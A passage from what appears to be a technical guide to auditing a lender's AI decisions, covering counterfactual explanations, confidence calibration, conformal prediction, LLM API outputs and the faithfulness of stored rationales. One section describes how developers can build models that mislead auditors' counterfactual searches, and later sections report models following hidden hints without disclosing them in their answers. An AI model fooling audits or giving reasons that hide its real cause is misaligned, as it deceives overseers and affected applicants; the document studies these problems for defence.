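They address the problem of choice by giving people several different answers. This would help the loan applicant with almost no drawback, but if the lender's model is secret, each additional answer reveals more of it. Someone who collected letters from enough refused applicants could reconstruct all eight rows of the loan table. The lender can at least store every answer for an auditor, even if it shows the applicant only two or three.

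### Models built to mislead the search

A dishonest developer can also exploit the search's tendency to get stuck. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that a search starting from an ordinary record finds only a large change that would reverse the decision, while a search from a slightly altered record finds a much smaller one. The developer can then alter the records of favoured people only. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year let the search find a much easier way for him to reverse the decision. An auditor who ran the usual search on the original records would find that men and women needed changes of similar size.

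On data about crime in American communities, the average change needed to reverse the manipulated model's decision was almost the same for mostly Black communities (35.7) as for the others (35.3). After the hidden alteration, the change needed for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of the earlier figure. The attack was much weaker on German loan data, where it roughly halved the change needed for men. Accuracy stayed almost the same in most tests, so an auditor could not have relied on poor predictions to detect the manipulation.

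The attack assumes that the developer knows which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tried it only on neural networks. Among the defences they tested, adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage on the crime data to a factor of 1.2, and letting the search change fewer features or using a smaller model also helped. An exhaustive search can't get stuck, so the attack would fail against the loan formula with its eight possible inputs. For larger models, the alteration would show if the lender honestly recorded each search's exact starting point, because that point would differ from the application.

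### Changing one input while the rest of life stays the same

Counterfactuals usually change some features and hold all others constant, which people can rarely do. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, closes her old bank account and opens a new one. She now gets points for her income but no longer for her account, so she scores 30 + 20 = 50 and the lender refuses her again. The explanation "If your income had been at least 40,000" was correct, but it omitted the condition that she keep her old account.

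Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make this point with length of employment, which drops to zero when someone changes jobs for a higher salary. Someone who waits for a raise instead gains length of employment as well as income, so a smaller raise may be enough. They add that in some models, increasing a feature helps only up to a point. A model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five, so an applicant who overshoots the advice could end up worse off. The loan formula has no such reversals.

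Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a lender would find it extremely hard to build an accurate model of how everything in a person's life connects, and harder still to explain it to the public. They add that someone checking her data for errors doesn't need such a model, because correcting a wrong income figure doesn't change her account. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weak defence of using them as advice. They concede that linked changes can undermine advice, and note that a counterfactual may change several features together.

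As a partial remedy, Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out answers that break known causal rules, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. The lender could do something similar by adding "provided you keep your present account" to its letter. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals while training the model, so that it later yields plausible and actionable ones. This can help the next applicant, but not someone an existing model has already refused.

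### Advice that goes out of date

A year may pass before the applicant earns 40,000. If the lender has raised the threshold to 65 by then, she will reapply with 60 points and be refused again. A clean payment record alone would no longer be enough either, so she would need both, which would give her 100 points. The original explanation was true when she received it, and the stored record would still pass its check against the old model and threshold.

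One response is to look for *robust* counterfactuals, which should still work after the model changes. The lender could advise the loan applicant to make both changes from the start. That advice would still work at any threshold up to 100, but she would have to do twice as much as she needs to today.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six robust counterfactual methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, one of them about home-equity credit. They generated each counterfactual once, then tested it on models that had changed in eight ways, including retraining on resampled data, a new random start and a different network design. Each original model had 200 changed versions.

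The results depended heavily on the kind of change. On breast tumour data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS, a method that protects against small shifts in a model's parameters, stayed valid after such shifts, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from a new random start. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, the figures were 96% and 50%. The small shifts altered under 1% of the models' predictions on average, while a new random start altered 4.6%, so a guarantee against small shifts covers the mildest kind of change. The tumour data were the worst case for APΔS. On the credit data, an average of 94.7% of its counterfactuals stayed valid across all eight kinds of change.

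A method called RobX did best, with survival rates of at least 99.4% throughout. It tries small random variations of a candidate answer and, if the model's outputs for them are too low or too uneven, moves the candidate towards a training case that the model safely accepts. But the stricter of its two settings always produced the largest changes of any method tested. On the credit data, those changes were about 43% larger than under the milder setting, with almost no gain in survival.

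Survival rates can also make a method look better than it is, because they leave out counterfactuals that never worked. On wine-quality data, only 72.8% of one method's counterfactuals worked on the original model, and 93.1% of those still worked after the model changed. Overall, 67.8% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after the change.

None of the eight changes in this benchmark moved the approval threshold, which a lender can change in a minute. High survival rates therefore don't guarantee that advice would still lead to approval if the threshold rose from 60 to 65.

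Other methods let the operator choose the safety margin. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a minimum average probability of approval across a group of plausible models. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a guarantee for a model change of a stated size. But a lender may update its model many times, and *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that both ordinary and robust counterfactuals lose validity as the changes accumulate. It proposes repairing stored counterfactuals after each update. In the loan example, the lender would write to the applicant when the threshold rises and keep the original answer beside the new one, so that the record still shows what she was told.

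Wachter and colleagues suggest a legal remedy instead. The lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period, even if its model would by then reject them. The lender would risk making some loans that its newer model would refuse, but could limit that risk by keeping the period short. A promise that runs past next March would be more useful to the applicant than a high survival rate, because she would know that a year of punctual payments would get her the loan.

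## Confidence scores: what they measure and how to check them

The language model recommended declining the applicant, and the lender stored a confidence score of 0.9 with the recommendation. Nobody can check that score from her case alone, because a single recommendation is either right or wrong. The lender has to count how many of the many recommendations with the same score were right.

### Measuring calibration

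Suppose the lender checks 500 old recommendations to see whether its scores are calibrated, that is, whether they match observed frequencies:

| Score | Recommendations | Correct | Gap | Share of all cases | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 216 (72%) | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

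ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and n is the total. The lender's ECE is 0.040 + 0.012 = 0.052.

Real scores take many values, so software sorts them into ranges called bins, often ten, and the choice of bins affects the measured error. If the lender put all 500 cases into one bin, the average score would be 0.78 and the accuracy 75.2%, for an error of only 0.028. The error would be this small because the model is overconfident in one group and slightly underconfident in the other, and the two partly cancel. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. It includes an example of a model with a true error of 0.5 that looks almost perfect when its scores are sorted into two bins.

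With few cases, chance can also make an accurate score look wrong. If 216 of 300 cases scored 0.7 were correct, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 67% to 77%, so the score may be exactly right. If 160 of 200 cases scored 0.9 were correct, the interval runs from 74% to 85%, so the score is too high.

A model can have no calibration error and still give useless scores. If it attached 0.752 to each of these recommendations, its ECE would be zero, but the lender couldn't use the scores to decide which ones to review. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The lender's scores have a Brier score of 0.189, slightly worse than the 0.186 for the constant score. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.72 would lower the lender's Brier score to 0.185.

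### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. A network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still improve on its training objective by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number.

Before a model reports probabilities, it calculates a raw number for each option. Temperature scaling divides all these numbers by the same value T and then converts them to probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The operator picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit the known outcomes of cases the model was not trained on. This changes the reported score but not which option ranks first, so the decision stays the same. Sampling temperature divides the same kind of numbers, but it affects which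 tokens the model writes.

In one of the 2017 tests, temperature scaling cut an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It would fail on the lender's 500 cases because a single T lowers both scores, and only one of them was too high. With two options, the best fit is a T of about 1.33, which turns 0.9 into 0.84 and 0.7 into 0.65, and raises the ECE slightly, to 0.055. Replacing each score with the accuracy observed in its bin would work better here, although the lender would need fresh cases to confirm it.

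The correction can still affect the applicant. Suppose the lender sends every recommendation with a score below 0.85 to an employee. The software would decline her automatically at the raw score of 0.9, but an employee would read her letter at the corrected score of 0.8.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting the score, the lender can report every answer that remains plausible. Split conformal prediction does this with a guaranteed error rate. For a 90% target and 99 past cases whose right answers the lender knows, the steps are:

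1. **Set the 99 cases aside** so that the model doesn't train on them.
2. **Give each case an error score**, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. **Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.** The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1), rounded up if necessary. Say the cut-off is 0.75.
4. **For a new applicant, keep every answer whose error score is at most 0.75**, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.25.

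If the model gives "decline" 0.9 and "approve" 0.1, only "decline" remains. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, both remain, and the lender has a good reason to pass the case to an employee.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is true however bad the model is, although a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

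But the 90% is an average over applicants. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. If one applicant in ten mentions an illness, the lender could likewise meet its 90% target exactly with sets that never contain the right answer for those applicants and always contain it for everyone else.

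No method can close this gap without further assumptions. When features vary continuously, guaranteeing coverage for each individual would require prediction ranges of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that no method can meet it with ranges much narrower than those needed for 99.5% coverage across the whole population.

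This result does not apply to the lender's formula, because the formula has only eight possible profiles. The lender could calibrate each profile separately with at least nine past cases for each. With only eight cases, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method would have to keep every answer. Letters are all different, so the lender would have to choose a few groups in advance, such as applicants who mention an illness. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to families of conditions chosen in advance, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software that estimates how far a method falls short of the individual guarantee.

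### Where a language model's score comes from

A score of 0.9 from a language model can come from quite different calculations.

| Signal | How the lender obtains it | Example for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the model's probabilities for "decline" and "approve" as the next token, then rescale them to add up to 1 | 0.72 and 0.08 become 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how sure it is | "95%" |
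| Agreement | Repeat the prompt and count the most common answer | 27 of 30, or 0.9 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeat the prompt, group answers with the same meaning, and measure how spread out the groups are | 0.33, where 0 means one group and 0.69 an even split between two |

Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group with the same meaning. It adds little when the answer is one of two fixed words, but it helps with free text, where "her income is too irregular" and "she lacks a steady income" should count as the same answer. Another model usually does the grouping and can make mistakes.

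Some methods combine these signals. An operator can ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get a finer score from a stated percentage. The model starts writing its confidence as "0." and the software reads the probability of each next digit, counting an 8 as 0.85 and a 9 as 0.95. The score is the average of these values, weighted by probability. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of 50%, the score is 0.90.

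Agreement depends on the same variation as replay noise. It measures how consistently the model answers, which is different from accuracy because a model can make the same mistake thirty times.

A field labelled "confidence" may not hold a probability. Delaunay worked out how five decision models calculate theirs. Four use 1 minus the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that an even split gives zero. The fifth measures how far the top probability lies above chance. With "decline" at 0.9 and "approve" at 0.1, the first formula gives 0.53 and the second 0.80. A lender that switched models without noticing the difference could send a different set of applicants to its staff.

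### What hosted models return

Any hosted model that writes text can state a percentage or answer the same prompt repeatedly, so the last three signals in the table are always available, though two of them require extra calls. Token probabilities are harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that some GPT-5 models rejected the request with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while GPT-5.1 returned some probabilities. For GPT-5.4, developers had to switch reasoning off to get them.

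Anthropic's interface offered no token probabilities in 2025. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin learned that Gemini did not yet return them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Google's own interface may differ. Since providers change these settings from one model to the next, the lender should send a test request to the exact version it uses. Decision models avoid the problem because they normally output a probability for every option.

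### How well the scores match reality

The confidence that small language models state is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A lender that stored these percentages would have nearly the same number in almost every file.

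The confidence scores of larger models vary in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 hosted models three times on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models.

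ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but a model also improves its Brier score by answering more questions correctly. The ranking therefore mixes calibration with knowledge. Quiz questions also have answers that someone can look up, which is rarely true of a loan. The results are a good reason to test the stated percentages of any model, and a weak basis for choosing one for reading letters.

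The other signals don't clearly solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated percentages and the probability of "True" for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, too close to show which signal is better with so few questions. The model solved hardly any of 50 competition maths problems. It gave a readable percentage on only three of them, and those percentages averaged 92%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on another science test. The ECE was 0.383 when the score came from the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, and 0.339 when the model judged its own answer.

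Delaunay's audit found that most of the decision models were much better calibrated. One of the tests, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share many words, but often one sentence doesn't follow from the other. In those cases, a model that judges by shared words will wrongly conclude that it does.

| Model and source of the score | Accuracy on HANS | ECE on HANS | ECE after temperature scaling |
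|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B, decision model | 66.3% | 0.213 | 0.042 |
| Tev1-4B, decision model | 93.3% | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Nimble-9B, decision model | 89.3% | 0.087 | 0.034 |
| Gemma4-8B, token probabilities | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Gemma4-8B, stated probabilities | 54.0% | 0.378 | 0.168 |

Gemma was much better calibrated when Delaunay read its token probabilities than when the model wrote its probabilities out, although the result for written probabilities comes from half as many cases. The smallest decision model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.037 on ordinary sentence pairs, so a lender that had tested it only on those would have missed its poor calibration on HANS. After temperature scaling, its scores on HANS were nearly calibrated, but it still got a third of the answers wrong.

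Poor calibration can also mean too little confidence. On invented hospital notes, the largest decision model, Clef-27B, answered every case correctly, yet its ECE was 0.091 because its average confidence was only about 0.91.

Delaunay then changed the inputs in ways that should not have mattered. Typing errors in a fifth of the longer words lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs by 10 percentage points and changed 17% of its answers. Its ECE rose by 0.03, which could be chance. Asking two questions in one request changed the smallest model's answer to the yes-or-no question in 11.7% of cases, but almost never changed Tev1-4B's answers. The second question was usually affected more, so a lender that combines questions should put the loan recommendation first or, better, ask for it separately.

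Training can improve or worsen the calibration of a model's confidence scores. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, worsened calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests training aimed at improving it. For scores that combined stated percentages and agreement, this training cut the ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on the kinds of questions used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other kinds. An ECE of 0.182 is still far too large for a lender that sets its cut-off at 0.85.

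### The outcomes a lender never sees

All of these tests require knowing the right answers. If a correct refusal is one where the applicant would have failed to repay, the lender can't check its refusals, because it never made those loans. The outcomes of all 500 checked recommendations above could be known only if the lender made some loans against the model's advice.

The lender cannot use the approved borrowers as a substitute. Under its formula, four of the eight profiles always lead to refusal, including the applicant's, so the lender has no repayment record for anyone like her. Conformal prediction fails for the same reason. Its guarantee requires the new applicant to come from the same population as the 99 past cases, which would all be people the lender had approved.

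Suppose the lender refused 400 people with a score of 0.9. It later learns from a credit agency that 40 of them borrowed elsewhere and that 30 of those failed to repay. The outcomes for the other 360 are unknown, so the share of correct refusals could be anywhere from 7.5% (30 of 400) to 97.5% (390 of 400). The lender can narrow that range with statistical methods that assume refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar features, but it has no data to test that assumption.

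A lender can check the model's refusals directly by lending to a random sample of the people it would refuse. If the lender approved 50 of the 400 at random and 30 failed to repay, the refusals would be right about 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%, which is enough to reject the score of 0.9. The lender would lose money on the 30 bad loans, and some of those borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't pay.

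A cheaper option is to define "right" as agreement with an experienced credit officer, which the lender can check for every applicant, including those it refused. But the score then predicts the officer's decision. If officers have wrongly refused people with irregular incomes for years, a model that copies them will still look well calibrated.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

Even when every outcome is known, calibration doesn't determine a single correct score for a person. In a hypothetical pool of applicants, half have a high income and, independently, half have a clean payment record. The repayment rate is 90% among applicants with both, 50% among those with only one, and 10% among those with neither.

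Model A uses only income. It gives people with a high income a 70% chance of repaying and everyone else 30%. Model B does the same with the payment record. Both are perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time, yet they lead to opposite decisions for half of all applicants. For example, someone with a low income and a clean record gets 30% from model A and 70% from model B.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It is hard to see in a record, because each file contains only the score from the model the lender happened to choose. An applicant who was refused might well want to know that an equally good model would have approved her. The lender can check by training several models with similar accuracy, running them all on the application, and storing how many would have declined it. If nearly all would have declined, the refusal doesn't depend on which of those models the lender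 chose, although a fault in the training data could affect them all. If they split evenly, the case should go to an employee.

### When the applicants change

Calibration is measured on the people in the test, so it may not hold as a lender's applicants change. If a large local employer closes, many applicants will be less likely to repay than last year's borrowers with the same income and payment history. The model will still give them the same scores, which will now be too favourable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

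Temperature scaling doesn't protect against this, because the operator fits T to old cases. Regular checks help, but they lag because loans take time to fail. If the lender waits a year to see who repays, its newest calibration figures describe people who applied a year ago. In the meantime, it can watch for changes in the applications, such as a sudden rise in irregular incomes, and rely less on the scores before the losses occur. It should also recalibrate whenever the provider changes the model or the lender changes the prompt.

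### What to store with a score

A score of 0.9 looks the same in the file whether the model reacted to the irregular income or to the illness, so the lender should keep it apart from the reasons. These entries let a later reader interpret it:

| Entry | In the loan record |
|---|---|
| Raw score | "Decline" 0.9, "approve" 0.1 |
| Signal and formula | Token probabilities, rescaled over the two options |
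| Other questions in the same request | None |
| Meaning of "right" | The credit officer agrees |
| Calibrated score | 0.8 |
| Calibration method, version and date | Observed accuracy per bin, version 3, March 2026 |
| Calibration data | 500 recommendations from 2025, with the results for each bin |
| Threshold and its effect | Below 0.85, so an employee reviewed the case |

For conformal prediction, the record also needs the target coverage, the number of calibration cases, the cut-off and the resulting set of answers. For agreement scores, it needs every answer, not just the percentage that agree.

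A lender that hasn't calibrated its scores should say so in the record. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) do this in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, which describes a system that uses GPT-4o to flag suspicious network traffic. They describe the model's stated confidence as uncalibrated, store it for later analysis, and base the decision only on the model's label.

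When the lender recalibrates, it should add the new score with its date and keep the old one. If it instead replaced the applicant's 0.8 with a recalibrated 0.88, an investigator would see a score above the threshold and wonder why an employee had reviewed her case.

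## Storing the reasons a language model gives

The applicant's file contains the sentence "The applicant's income is irregular and may not cover the repayments." This sentence could have come from any of five sources, and most of them could not have affected the language model's recommendation to refuse the application. A reader would still take the sentence as the model's reason for that recommendation.

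| Source of the text | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the recommendation | Influence the recommendation | Guarantee that it did, or that nothing else did |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Name the right cause | Have influenced the recommendation |
| Provider's summary of the chain of thought | Report what the model wrote before it decided | Reveal a cause that the chain of thought left out |
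| Justification from a second model or a second call | Point to passages that reruns show to matter | Observe how the first call reached its answer |
| Logic solver that also computes the decision | Give the actual derivation | Show that the solver received the right rules and facts |

### Before or after the recommendation

A language model builds on what it has already written, so only reasoning that comes before the word "decline" can help produce it. Even that reasoning may have little effect, because the answer can be determined early and the model can then write reasoning that leads up to it.

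When a model gives its reasons and decision in one reply, it is easy to overlook which came first. In the system for detecting cyberattacks described by Kong and colleagues, GPT-4o had to return a label, a confidence score and a one-sentence rationale, in that order, so it wrote the rationale after the label. The prompt also included instructions to work through several steps in an "internal monologue" before deciding, but it limited the output to those three fields, so there was no monologue to store. A lender that uses a similar format should put the field for reasons first.

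Suppose the lender's model writes this before its recommendation:

> Her income changes from month to month, so she may be unable to pay in a weak month. I recommend declining.

A minute later, the lender asks why the model recommended declining, and it replies:

> I recommended declining because the applicant's irregular income may not cover the repayments.

The two texts agree, but they are not independent evidence of why the model made its recommendation. The same model produced both from the same letter, and irregular income is the obvious reason to give for refusing a loan. If the second request included the first answer, the model may have just reworded it. The model could also have written the same two texts if the illness had changed its recommendation.

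Some invented numbers illustrate how weak the evidence is. Suppose the model cites irregular income in 95% of the refusals that irregular income caused, and in 90% of those that an illness caused. An investigator who at first considers the two causes equally likely should raise the probability of irregular income from 50% to only 51% after reading one rationale that cites it. A second such rationale would raise it to only 53%, even if the model had written it independently of the first. Two conflicting rationales would be more informative, because they can't both be complete.

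### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

A lender that uses a hosted reasoning model from one of these three providers doesn't receive the full chain of thought. The table shows what each provider offered, according to documentation from May 2026 for Google and late 2026 for the other two.

| Provider | Full chain of thought | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | On request | By default, if OpenAI doesn't store the response |
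| Anthropic | No | On request for newer models | Yes, whenever the model reasons |
| Google | No | On request, and sometimes empty | Yes |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the summary preserves the key ideas. Customers can't check whether it does, because they never see the original reasoning. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer may not help either, since several newer Claude models may refuse.

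The customer cannot read the encrypted reasoning and can only send it back so that the model can continue from it. If the lender later asks for an explanation in the same conversation and returns the encrypted reasoning, the model may be able to draw on what it originally wrote. In a new conversation without that reasoning, the model has only the letter and the recommendation to work from.

Providers can also discard reasoning that a customer sends back. OpenAI does so if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so if anyone has edited the text before the reasoning, so a lender can't change the letter and keep the original reasoning in place. OpenAI's reply can state why it removed the reasoning, and the lender should store that message. Google Cloud's *thought signatures* similarly tie encrypted reasoning to the same conversation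 history, model and project.

An encrypted block shows little more than that the model produced some reasoning. It may be useless once the provider retires the model. The lender should still keep it unchanged, along with the number of reasoning tokens, which indicates how much text is missing. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were hidden reasoning.

The reasoning text that customers receive can change from one model to the next. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Requested summaries can also be missing. JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one summary setting had stopped returning any text. Unless the lender also logs whether it requested a summary, an empty field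 in the record could mean either that it didn't ask for one or that none was returned.

A lender that needs the full text of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's open-weight models provide this text. The guide advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. The lender could keep the text for investigators and send the applicant a checked explanation instead.

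Storing only the final answer can lose a lot. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, Young searched its thinking and its answer for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
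|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with keywords only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The keyword search probably exaggerates the difference between thinking and answers, because some keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear for unrelated reasons and had more chances to do so in the thinking, which usually ran to thousands of tokens. The gap is still large enough to make a final answer a poor substitute for the full text. Young compared thinking with answers, so the figures don't show how much a provider's summary of the thinking leaves out.

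### A second call that can't change the decision

Kong and colleagues also tried a more disciplined way to get an explanation after the decision. Their system uses one call to GPT-4o to label a message between industrial machines as normal or critical. Each message is reduced to a short string of codes for features such as the command, the message length and the time since the last message. A second call to the same model, with a different prompt, receives the message and the label. It must keep the label and justify it by copying the codes that support it, naming the type of risk and proposing one edit that should reverse the label.

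Fixing the label keeps the explanation from altering the decision. It also means that the second call has to defend the label even when it is wrong. Its advantage over an ordinary rationale is that copied codes are easy to test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited codes appear in the message | 100% |
| Label stays the same when only the cited codes remain | 95.64% |
| Label changes when the cited codes are removed | 73.15% |
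| Label changes after the proposed edit | 23.43% |

The first result confirms only that the model copied correctly. The next two are better evidence that the cited codes mattered, but the messages had only a handful of codes, and the researchers didn't report the effect of removing the same number at random. Removing the cited codes changed 95.27% of critical labels and 44.19% of normal ones. The proposed edits usually failed, so a lender should run any such suggestion through the model before passing it to an applicant.

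In 1.13% of critical cases, the second call cited no high-risk code, and the system marked these cases for a "silent retry". A lender that adopts this practice should keep the failed attempts. Otherwise the record would show only the plausible explanation it got after repeating the request.

For the loan, the second call would copy sentences from the letter. A useful check would be to ask the model to justify approving the loan based on the same letter. If it justified "approve" as convincingly as "decline", the fluency of its explanation would be little evidence of the real reason.

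### What to store with a rationale

The lender can label the explanation it requested a minute after the recommendation like this:

| Entry | In the loan record |
|---|---|
| Kind of text | Explanation requested afterwards |
| Writer | Exact model version, the same as for the recommendation |
| Time | One minute after the recommendation |
| Prompt | Full text, including the earlier recommendation |
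| Access to earlier reasoning | Encrypted reasoning returned; no removal reported |
| Passages cited | "My income changes from month to month", third sentence of the letter |
| Power to change the decision | None |
| Attempts | One, stored in full |

If the text is a provider's summary, the writer is the provider's summarising model. If the lender doesn't know which model that is, it should enter "unknown" rather than the name of the model that made the recommendation.

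The model in the example did not cite a passage from the letter, so the lender would have to ask it for exact quotations. Software can then check that each quotation appears there. A person should also read the surrounding sentences, because "my income changes from month to month" would mean something different if the applicant had added "but never falls below 2,500".

### Reasons computed by a solver

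All the methods so far leave the decision to a language model and then try to find out why it decided as it did. VERDICT, the system for matching patients to clinical trials in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, limits the model to reading and writing. It works in four steps:

1. **A language model translates the trial's requirements into logical conditions** and links each to its source text.
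2. **The model looks up each condition in the patient's record.** It marks the value as observed, filled in by a stated policy or unresolved.
3. **A solver computes the decision**, the assumptions behind it and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.
4. **A language model puts the solver's results into words.**

Suppose the lender's rule for letters is "decline if income is irregular, unless savings cover three repayments". The model finds irregular income in a letter that doesn't mention savings. If the lender's policy treats unmentioned savings as zero, the solver declines and the record attributes the zero to that policy. Without such a policy, the solver looks for a value that would allow approval, so it approves and lists sufficient savings as an assumption for someone to confirm.

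The rule doesn't mention illness, so the solver can't use it. The illness could still affect the decision through the second step, for example if the model classifies the applicant's income as irregular only because she lost pay while sick. The solver would then correctly derive a refusal from a doubtful fact.

VERDICT, which lets a solver decide, was no less accurate than systems in which a language model decides when tested on two datasets of invented patient records. The F1 score combines the share of reported matches that are right with the share of true matches that are found, and a perfect score is 1.

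| Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence, because a panel of GPT-5 judges supplied the right answers and a clinician checked only a sample. Another solver-based system, tested with the last three models, scored between 0.470 and 0.700, below the best system without a solver each time, so using a solver doesn't by itself explain the advantage.

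VERDICT's larger advantage is consistency. The researchers wrote a policy for missing information and tested how often two systems without a solver reached the decision the policy required. The systems did so in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the policy and 65% to 68% with it in the prompt. Applying the policy to each condition separately raised the rate to between 71% and 81%. A lender that adds its rules to a prompt therefore can't assume the model will follow them.

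Reasons from systems without a solver were also unreliable. When the researchers edited patients' records so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer held, these systems reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician found about 80% of the sampled edits valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the failures.

One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 cases against one system, with three ties, and in 11 against the other, with two ties. This small test measures how useful the explanations seemed, while the argument that they are faithful depends on the solver.

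The drawback is that someone must first translate the rules into logic. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's answers differed from the official ones in 59 of 363 cases. Ten of these came from errors in translating the text into logic. In another 31, VERDICT translated the criteria correctly but treated missing information differently from the benchmark, which didn't specify how to treat it. The lender would face the same problem, because it would have to define "irregular", decide how to treat missing information about savings and write a rule for every other fact that may count.

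If the lender could do all that in advance, it would hardly need a model to judge the letter. A solver suits the parts of a decision that already follow written rules, such as a minimum income. But an applicant may describe an unusual situation that no rule covers, and this could not affect the decision unless the lender sent such letters to an employee.

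## Testing whether a rationale names the real cause

The applicant's file gives irregular income as the model's reason for recommending a refusal. Nobody can tell from that sentence whether the income, the illness or something else led to the recommendation. Researchers avoid this problem by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the model's rationale mentions it.

Many people who rely on rationales don't test whether they name the real cause. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

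### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

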